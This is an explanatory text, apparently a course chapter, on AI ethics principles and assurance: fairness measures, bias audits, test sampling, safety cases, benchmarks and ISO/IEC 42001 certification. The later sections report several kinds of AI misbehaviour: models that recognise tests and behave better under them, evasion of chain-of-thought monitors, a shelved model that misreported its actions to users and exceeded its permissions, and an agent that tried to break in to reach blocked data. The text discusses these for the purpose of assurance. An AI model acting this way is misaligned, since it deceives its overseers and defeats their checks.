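- **A professional history.** Doctors have revised their standards over centuries, often after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, for instance. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does.
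- **Proven methods for applying principles.** Ethics committees, professional boards and peer review help doctors settle hard cases, and those decisions guide later ones. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A professional body can expel a software engineer, who can usually carry on working.

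Mittelstadt also argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings, which depend on a person's political and moral views. People who disagree about what fairness requires can all sign a document in favour of it, and they discover the disagreement only when somebody writes a specific rule. Agreement on the word therefore doesn't support any particular rule, and each step from principle to practice needs its own justification.

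The comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is. Mittelstadt concedes that professional standards haven't prevented all negligence and that hospitals face financial pressure too. His point about accountability is now dated, because the EU has passed a law on AI and the UK consortium is trying to build a profession, although for people who assess AI systems rather than those who develop them. The argument about contested words has held up better, because people can still disagree about what "fair" means under a new law.

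### Do written codes change what people do?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influences decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it.

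All participants then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who saw the code of ethics and those who didn't in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals.

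The experiment shows that a brief look at a code does little, at least when people make hypothetical choices. It is weaker evidence about codes in general. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code added to that message. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed modest effects. In a question about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code picked one option, against 15 of the 34 who didn't, and a gap that size can easily arise by chance. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

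More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may influence developers more than rules do. But the study didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

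A broader review of research, which Mittelstadt cites, found that merely having a code of ethics has no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes do have an effect when organisations enforce them and make them part of everyday work. Publishing a promise of fairness would therefore probably change little at the company with the hiring tool unless a manager's bonus, a product release or somebody's job depended on keeping it.

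### What principles are good for

Defenders of principles can accept this evidence and reply that principles have another use, because an assurance engagement has no criteria without some statement of values. An auditor can't measure everything about a hiring tool, and the principle of fairness gives her a reason to compare rejection rates for women and men rather than for applicants with long and short surnames.

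A published principle also gives people grounds for complaint. An applicant who suspects bias can quote the company's promise, and a journalist or trade union can ask what the company has done to keep it. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false promises to consumers as deception, so a statement written for publicity may have legal consequences.

Principles can also become law. The EU AI Act's preamble refers to the expert group's work, and the Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Mittelstadt worried that companies' declarations would give policymakers a reason not to regulate, but in the EU the guidelines prepared the way for a statute. His worry fits the UK better, where the government chose principles over new legislation in its 2023 white paper.

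### From a principle to a threshold

To find out whether the hiring tool is fair, somebody has to turn the principle into a requirement, choose a measure for it, and set a threshold for passing.

| Step | In the hiring example | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The company treats applicants fairly | That fairness matters for this tool |
| Requirement | The tool must not reject qualified women more often than qualified men | That fairness concerns mistakes, rather than the number of women hired |
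| Measure | The share of qualified applicants rejected, calculated separately for women and men, with two recruiters judging who is qualified without seeing names | Whose judgement counts as the right answer |
| Threshold | A gap of at most 3 percentage points | How much unequal treatment to tolerate |

A data scientist can calculate the measure, but can't calculate that the threshold should be 3 points. A looser threshold leaves more women wrongly rejected, and a stricter one may force the company to collect more data or give up a tool that helps it in other ways. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a well-known threshold called the four-fifths rule. They generally took it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate was below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. The rule compares the share of all applicants selected from each group, qualified or not, so a tool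 could pass it and still reject too many qualified women.

### Why one tool can be both fair and unfair

The choice of measure matters because a tool often can't satisfy every reasonable one. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of those rated high risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true at once, and that one largely explained the other. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

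FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the hiring tool's "yes" means that it shortlists an applicant, the symbols have these meanings within any one group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
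- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool shortlists.

Suppose a job requires several years' experience, and 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 people under 40 apply. Half of the older group are qualified (p = 0.5), but only a fifth of the younger group are (p = 0.2). In both groups, 80% of the applicants the tool selects are qualified (PPV = 0.8), and the tool rejects 20% of the qualified applicants (FNR = 0.2).

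The tool shortlists 400 of the 500 qualified older applicants. The PPV is 0.8, so these 400 make up 80 per cent of an older shortlist of 500. The other 100 come from the 500 unqualified older applicants, so the FPR is 100/500, or 0.20. The tool shortlists 160 of the 200 qualified younger applicants. These 160 make up 80 per cent of a younger shortlist of 200. The other 40 come from the 800 unqualified younger applicants, so the FPR is 40/800, or 0.05.

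| What "fair" could mean | Over 40 | Under 40 | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted applicant is equally likely to be qualified | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| A qualified applicant is equally likely to be rejected | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| An unqualified applicant is equally likely to be shortlisted | 20% | 5% | No |
| The tool shortlists the same share of each group | 50% | 20% | No |

To make the false positive rates equal, the company would have to give up one of the other equalities. If it shortlists 20 per cent of unqualified younger applicants, the younger group's shortlist will contain 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people, and recruiters will learn to give less weight to a younger candidate's place on it. If it instead lowers the older group's false positive rate to 0.05 and keeps the PPV at 0.8, the tool can shortlist only 100 of the 500 qualified older applicants. The conflict disappears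 if the base rates are equal or if the tool never shortlists an unqualified person, but neither is common.

In the COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these base rates, and with PPV and FNR equal across the two groups, the identity gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual difference was larger because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

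Which kind of equality matters most depends on how mistakes affect people. In court, a false positive may deprive someone of their liberty, so there is a strong case for equalising the false positive rate. In hiring, a false positive gives an applicant an interview, and the qualified people whom the tool rejects have the more serious complaint. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to employment, where law or policy may favour hiring groups in equal proportion. The base rate also needs scrutiny, because if "qualified" means "someone our recruiters used to hire", the figures already reflect past prejudice, and equalising the positive predictive value would reproduce it.

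### Principles for a particular model

AI developers also write principles for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

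The values in OpenAI's Model Spec are as general as the OECD's principles, but the rest of the document attaches specific requirements to many of them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the structure in use that March. Hard rules, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic harm, apply whatever a user or developer says. Defaults, such as the model's tone, apply until somebody asks for something else. A chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in case they conflict, and paired examples show an acceptable answer beside an unacceptable one.

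Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version of the Model Spec with the previous one. The fundamental commitments and the chain of command were essentially unchanged, and a new section tells models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers. He points out that the five values often conflict, and an easy example doesn't show which should take priority. This is the gap Mittelstadt described, but one company controls this document and could fill the gap by adding harder cases.

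OpenAI presents its Model Spec as a target. The company said in March that it usually aims up to three months ahead of what its models do, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a similar caveat about the October version. A dishonest answer from a model therefore doesn't prove the document false. Outsiders could check adherence only if OpenAI made a narrower claim, such as that a named version of a model follows a named rule in at least 99 per cent of a defined set of situations. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report how far their models follow such documents and how they ensure adherence.

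OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of test scenarios in March, before the October text. According to the instructions for the tests, the company collected 20 answers to each prompt, had another model grade each answer five times, and took the median grade. As in red teaming, 20 attempts can easily miss a rare fault. The grading model may also share the tested model's blind spots, so people should check a sample of its grades. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on another OpenAI release, objects more generally to using a model's scores on everyday tasks to make broad claims about its alignment.

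Testers need to observe what agents do, because a written answer about what an agent would do is much weaker evidence. The October Spec instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. A tester could check whether an agent follows this instruction by giving it a working copy of a website, blocking access to the data it is looking for, and recording whether it tries to break in, as the agent in the Medicare case did.

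Some of the promises concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the model's. The company has committed never to use system messages, the instructions it gives a model before a conversation, to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. Test prompts can't establish whether OpenAI keeps these promises. An assessor would need to see the system messages in use and the goals OpenAI sets in training, and to question the staff who decide on them.

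## How does AI assurance test a claim about an AI system?

An assessor can't test a claim as vague as "our hiring tool is fair", so she first asks the company for a narrower one that specific results would disprove.

### From the claim to the report

Suppose they settle on this wording: "When version 3 of the tool sifts applications for customer service jobs in the UK, it selects women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men." The opening words give the context of use. If the company later installs version 4, or uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs, the claim no longer applies.

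The assessor and the company then agree on the criteria. The 80 per cent figure is one, but they also have to decide whether "selects" means an interview or only a place on the shortlist, what to do about applicants who didn't give their sex, and how many applications are enough. They should write this down before anyone sees the results, so that a manager who dislikes the answer can't try other definitions until the tool passes.

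Published standards help with some of these decisions. The UK government matches types of standard to the questions in a bias audit, including what "bias" means in this setting, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. The government claims in its guide that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". For the question of how much bias is acceptable, though, it points to ISO/IEC documents that describe kinds of bias and ways to measure or reduce them but don't set a pass mark that a company could apply to its hiring tool.

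The assessor next obtains the tool's decisions and checks the records before calculating any rates. If version 2 made half of the decisions, or if staff deleted the files of applicants who withdrew, she can't use the rates to test the claim. She then compares the result with the criteria and considers what else could explain it. Her report needs to state the assessment's limits along with its conclusion, because "no evidence of bias" means little if she had data on only 40 people.

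A bias audit suits this claim, but other claims need other techniques:

| Technique | In the hiring example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Staff list what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how serious each problem is | Which problems to test for first | Whether any of them has happened, or a risk nobody thought of |
| Impact assessment | Staff and applicants work out who would gain or lose if the tool replaced a recruiter's first reading | Effects on people that no accuracy score covers | How large those effects will turn out to be |
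| Bias audit | An auditor compares selection rates for women and men | A gap in results between groups | Why the gap exists |
| Performance test | Testers run the tool on CVs that recruiters have already judged | How often the tool agrees with recruiters on CVs like these | Whether the recruiters were right |
| Red teaming | Testers hide instructions in CVs | That a particular attack works | That no attack works |
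| Formal verification | Engineers prove that the software never emails a file without a recruiter's approval | That a precisely stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Whether it was the right property to prove |
| Monitoring in use | Staff log the tool's decisions and compare the rates as they accumulate | Changes after release | Harm that leaves no trace in the logs |

DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's science and technology department, places these techniques along a system's life, from scoping to retirement. Impact assessment can begin at scoping, before there is anything to test. Bias audits first appear at the development stage, which is oddly late, since the catalogue's definition of a bias audit includes checking the input data for unfair bias. A company that checks its past hiring records for bias before training a system on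 them may avoid having to train it twice.

### Impact assessment

A risk assessment can include the company's own losses, such as damage to its reputation, while an impact assessment covers the system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment. The team describes the system and its purpose, then lists the people it could affect, including people who will never use it. For the hiring tool, these include applicants, the recruiters whose work will change, and people who don't apply because they have heard that a machine will read their CV.

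For each group, the team asks what could happen, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it. It compares the tool with the alternatives, including continuing to read CVs by hand. Someone with the authority to cancel the project then decides whether to go ahead and on what conditions.

This work can reveal problems that testing one employer's tool would miss. If most call centres in a city rent the same tool, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them, even though each employer's selection rates look fine. An impact assessment can raise that possibility, but its findings are forecasts, and the people making them often want the project to proceed. DSIT therefore lists impact evaluation as a separate technique, which assessors carry out once a system is in place. If the company kept its original forecasts, the evaluators can check them against what happened.

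### A bias audit with 800 applicants

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply, and the tool selects 200 men and 90 women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. New York City requires employers to publish such ratios for some hiring tools.

If the claim is only about these 800 people, 0.75 is the exact ratio and the tool has failed. But the company usually wants to know how the tool will treat future applicants, in which case these 800 are a sample. With six more women on the shortlist, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the tool would have passed. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.61 to 0.92. The whole interval is below 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between women and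 men. But the interval includes 0.8, so the assessor can't be confident that the ratio would stay below the threshold with a larger sample.

The ratio is unreliable in small samples. With 20 of 50 men and 9 of 30 women selected, it is still 0.75, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 1.43. A company that monitors its tool monthly might see only 80 applicants in a month. Even if the tool selects 40 per cent of both sexes in the long run, its ratio would fall below 0.8 in roughly one month in five. Staff would waste a lot of time investigating every such month, so they would do better to combine several months of data before drawing a conclusion.

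In very large samples, by contrast, the tool can pass the four-fifths rule even when chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If it selects 40 per cent of 50,000 men and 38 per cent of 50,000 women, the gap is statistically significant, but the ratio is 0.95 and the tool passes easily. An auditor should report both results, because the four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap and a significance test assesses whether chance could have produced it.

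Neither calculation explains the gap. The 800 people might have applied for two different jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Evening shift | 150 of 250 (60%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Day shift | 50 of 250 (20%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |
| Both | 200 of 500 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

For each shift, the tool selects women and men at the same rate. The overall ratio is 0.75 because three-quarters of the women applied for the day shift, which is harder to get. The company may still have advertised the evening shift where few women would see it, but that would be a fault in the advertising, which changing the model wouldn't fix.

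A good ratio doesn't rule out discrimination either. Suppose the tool selects 120 of the 300 women, giving a ratio of 1. It might have selected 90 of the 150 women under 40 but only 30 of the 150 aged 40 or over, while treating men of all ages alike. Older women would have a serious complaint, but comparing women with men wouldn't show it. Whether a tool appears fair can also depend on the choice of fairness measure, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

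To find out whether the tool responds to an applicant's sex, the auditor can copy a few hundred CVs, change only the details that signal sex, such as first names, and submit both versions. If the scores differ consistently, those details caused the difference. She may still miss subtler signals, such as a career break, because changing those would also change the applicant's experience.

### What 300 clean trials establish

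A claim about reliability might be that the tool's summaries include every qualification applicants state in their CVs. To check this, testers draw 300 CVs at random from last year's applications, compare each one with its summary, and find no missing qualifications.

The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the tool fails on a share p of CVs, the chance that it handles 300 independent ones without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

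p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a tool completes about 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. A tool that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. Statisticians estimate this bound with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials when none has failed.

For a company that receives 50,000 applications a year, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 500 people with missing qualifications. The testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. The trials also have to be independent. If the testers made their 300 CVs by lightly rewording 30 originals, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 trials, for which the bound is nearly 10 per cent.

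The bound also depends on future CVs resembling the test CVs. Suppose the tool fails only on scanned CVs, and on a fifth of those, and scans make up 2 per cent of last year's applications. Its overall failure rate is 0.4 per cent, and it has about a 30 per cent chance of showing no failures in 300 trials. Next year the company recruits through job centres that scan every CV, and half of its applications arrive as scans. The failure rate rises to 10 per cent, ten times the bound, even though the model has not changed and the testers made no mistake.

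An attacker creates the same problem deliberately. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the tool rank an applicant first, and one CV in a million contains it by chance. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers the phrase will put it in every CV he sends, and the tool will fail on all of them. Random sampling measures how often ordinary users will run into a fault, but an attacker needs only one fault and can keep looking for it. Red teamers look for faults too, but if they find none, no formula converts their effort into an upper bound on the failure rate, because the next attacker may search differently.

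Formal verification covers every permitted input, not just a sample. Engineers write a property in mathematical form and prove that the software always satisfies it, even for inputs an attacker would choose. This works well for a small component with a clear job, such as the code that blocks outgoing email until a recruiter approves it. A claim such as "treats applicants fairly" is harder to verify because someone has to translate it into mathematics first. Engineers could prove that changing the "sex" field on the application form never changes a score, but if the tool also uses the name of the applicant's school, it could still mark down applicants who attended girls' schools.

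### Putting the evidence into an argument

The assessor may now have a bias audit, a performance test, a red team's report and a proof about outgoing email, and none of them alone establishes that the company should use the tool. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to an overall claim. For the hiring tool, a short one might contain:

- **Claim:** Version 3 is acceptably fair to women and men who apply for customer service jobs in the UK.
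- **Argument:** The tool is acceptably fair if it selects women and men at similar rates for each job, and if a recruiter promptly reviews any rejection that an applicant disputes.
- **Evidence:** The selection rates for each shift, and a log of disputed rejections with the dates of review.
- **Rebuttal:** Only 12 applicants disputed a rejection, perhaps because the rejection email doesn't mention that they can.

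The company could answer this rebuttal by rewriting the email and waiting for new figures, or by weakening the claim. Either way, a reader can see which step is in doubt. If the company had provided only separate test reports, readers might not have noticed that the fairness of the whole arrangement depended on the wording of an email.

Safety engineers developed the method for dangerous machinery. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues recount this history and extend the method to ethics. They use Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers at the University of York devised in the 1990s to diagram such arguments. The main claim goes at the top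 of the diagram, the supporting claims and a note of the reasoning that connects them go below it, and references to the evidence go at the bottom.

The main claim is that using a particular system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. Here, "ethically acceptable" means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Three supporting arguments each address one principle: the system benefits people, it causes no unjustified harm, and it respects human autonomy. Each argument includes a table showing how benefits, risks or constraints fall on each group. A fourth argument, about justice, uses the three tables to establish whether the overall distribution is equitable. Transparency supports all four arguments, because readers need information about the system, and about how people made decisions about it, before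 they can trust any of them.

Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imagined robo-taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide. Passengers might get cheaper journeys, residents cleaner air, and the operator a profit. A team would enter these in the table of benefits, then record who bears the remaining risk of a collision. If passengers got most of the benefit and pedestrians most of the risk, the justice argument would be hard to defend even if there were fewer accidents overall.

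This partly answers Mittelstadt's complaint that principles don't lead to particular decisions, because a team has to say which groups gain, which lose and why that is acceptable. It doesn't remove the underlying disagreement. A taxi driver who loses his living to the service will probably object, and the diagram can't determine whether his objection is reasonable. Porter and colleagues intend the pattern to support people's judgement, and want those affected to help fill it in. Their paper illustrates the pattern with a hypothetical service, so it offers no evidence that the pattern improves teams' decisions.

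### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have begun to use the same method. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case needs objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. For the models of that time, a developer could argue that the model wasn't capable of causing a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause one.

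In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report, close to a full safety case, on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that its limited abilities and the company's monitoring would make serious sabotage hard to carry out unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not quite negligible. METR, an outside research organisation that reviewed the report, agreed with this conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

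A safety case can also cover a model that is still being trained. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on metal fatigue, but developers have no comparable record for a model that is more capable than any before it.

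### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this criticism for years. She argues that someone asked to show that a system is safe will usually manage to, so engineers should look for ways it could be unsafe.

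The standard example of a failed safety case is the one that contractors completed in 2005 for Britain's fleet of Nimrod military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard, which they should have found while preparing it.

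Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. A test report without such an argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the test CVs resemble the real ones, but readers may not notice them. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and simpler, and to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

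Another response is to assign someone to argue against the safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes OpenAI guidelines under which a second member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. 卜 also reports a plan to pause all affected training if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

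These arrangements address the criticism, but OpenAI was still introducing them when it published the guidelines, so it is too early to say how well they work. The dissenter also works for the company whose training run is in question. Outsiders could judge them better if OpenAI published how often dissent reports change or stop a run.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Much of the evidence in such arguments comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. A vendor might tell the company that the language model in the hiring tool scores 90 per cent on a "reasoning" benchmark. Whether that score is evidence of reasoning depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure.

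*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Around 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

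Just 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores two points higher than another is better or scored higher by chance on the questions asked. An impact ratio without a confidence interval has the same problem.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from a mathematics exam in which calculators are forbidden. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

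The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer examined 46 of the papers, the two reviewers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also stops at 2024, so it leaves out most tests of AI agents. But the problems it describes are basic enough that a buyer should look for them in any benchmark. For the hiring tool, a few hundred of the company's own CVs, scored by its own recruiters, would probably be more informative than a famous benchmark. Researchers are also looking for ways to measure validity itself, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

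### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who relies on a test, even a well-designed one, assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen programmed its emissions software to detect tests and lower emissions during them. A language model can develop similar behavior without anyone intending it, if it detects signs that a situation is artificial and behaves better as a result.

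This undermines the calculation with 300 trials. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and follows a rule in all of those, but breaks it in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. It would fail to recognise about 15 of the 300 trials, and would have a 47 per cent chance of passing them all. If it passed, the assessor would report an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate, although the rate in actual use would be 5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because the model would recognise most of those as well.

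GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, has made this a practical concern. The AI news publication Transformer described the model as remarkably aware of being evaluated, and noted the worry that it might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. Awareness alone doesn't prove pretence, since a model could recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To tell the difference, testers have to compare how the model behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it doesn't.

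One way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, because it may mention the suspicion there. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read this text. The evidence came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to try, so it shows that the model can evade monitors but is weaker evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. In the same assessment, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That result is encouraging, but a model that is aware of being tested could distort it.

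Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by replaying tasks from actual use. They can also monitor the model after release, when there is no test to recognise. According to 卜, OpenAI's training guidelines include tracking whether models notice a test and change their behaviour. For the hiring tool, the company could mix the auditor's CVs in with the day's real applications, so that neither the model nor the recruiters could easily tell them apart.

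### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal, 28 September). The company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help.

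Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it didn't always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety.

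The case follows the path from claim to conclusion fairly closely. OpenAI needed to be able to claim that the model was reliable enough to release. Its criterion included comparison with the previous model, and it had evidence from alignment tests. The evidence went against the claim, and the company gave up a product it had been about to launch. This finding is more believable than a pass would have been, because a company has little reason to invent a result that stops its own release. Test awareness also makes a poor result hard to dismiss, since a model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is.

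Outsiders still can't check the decision, because the press reports don't give the failure rates, the number of trials or the threshold the model missed. Without those details, it's impossible to tell from outside whether the model fell just short or failed badly, or whether earlier models would have met the same standard. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, which makes this a first-party assessment.

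A company that cancels a model's release must still decide whether its own staff may use the model, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage inside the company too. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring before the model reaches the public.

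## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside certifier has checked whether a company studies how its AI systems may affect people, and whether it has policies, controls and records for dealing with those effects. The standard, published in December 2023, covers managing AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 27001 covers managing information security and doesn't require any of those AI measures.

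### What the two standards have in common

ISO gives its management system standards a common structure, so clauses 4 to 10 have the same headings in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Advisera's *ISO 42001 vs. ISO 27001*, a clause-by-clause comparison, rates the differences in most of these clauses as low.

The company first chooses a scope, which might be the whole business or only the hiring tool and the team that runs it. Staff then assess the risks within that scope and decide how to treat each one. They check the controls they chose against Annex A, a list of reference controls at the back of each standard, to avoid missing anything obvious.

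A company's statement of applicability lists the controls it uses and those it leaves out, with reasons. For example, a company that uses a rented model might leave out some controls on model development. Companies often show this document only to customers who ask for it, but a buyer can learn far more from it than from the certificate about what the auditor had to check.

Both standards also require an internal audit and a management review. In the internal audit, someone who doesn't run the process compares what staff do with what the rules require. In the management review, senior managers consider the audit results and other evidence and decide what to change.

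### From application to renewal

Certifiers of either kind of system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the standard's requirements, along with newer ones for AI, in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The process has four steps.

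1. **Stage 1.** The auditor reads the company's policies, risk assessment and other documents, and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, who works for the certifier Schellman, puts this at one or two days. The auditor warns the company about gaps that could count against it later, and may postpone stage 2.
2. **Stage 2.** Over one to three weeks, by Sigman's estimate, auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records. They check whether the company follows its own policies as well as the standard.
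3. **Surveillance.** The certifier returns at least once a calendar year for a shorter audit, the first time within 12 months of granting the certificate.
4. **Renewal.** The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier repeats a full audit before it expires.

An auditor who finds that the company has broken a requirement records a nonconformity. Never having assessed the impact of any of its AI systems would probably be a major nonconformity, and the certifier would have to verify that the company had fixed it before issuing a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, such as a single late review, the certifier can accept a plan to fix it. The auditor is not allowed to recommend a particular solution, because a later audit would then be a check on the auditor's own advice. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify the company.

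Auditors check samples, and their reports must include a disclaimer about this. If a company has 200 impact assessments, 10 of them badly out of date, an auditor who picks five at random has a 77 per cent chance of missing all 10. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that its first surveillance audit under 42001, in November 2025, produced no findings. That is a good result, but it doesn't mean that every record was correct.

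### Different risks and different controls

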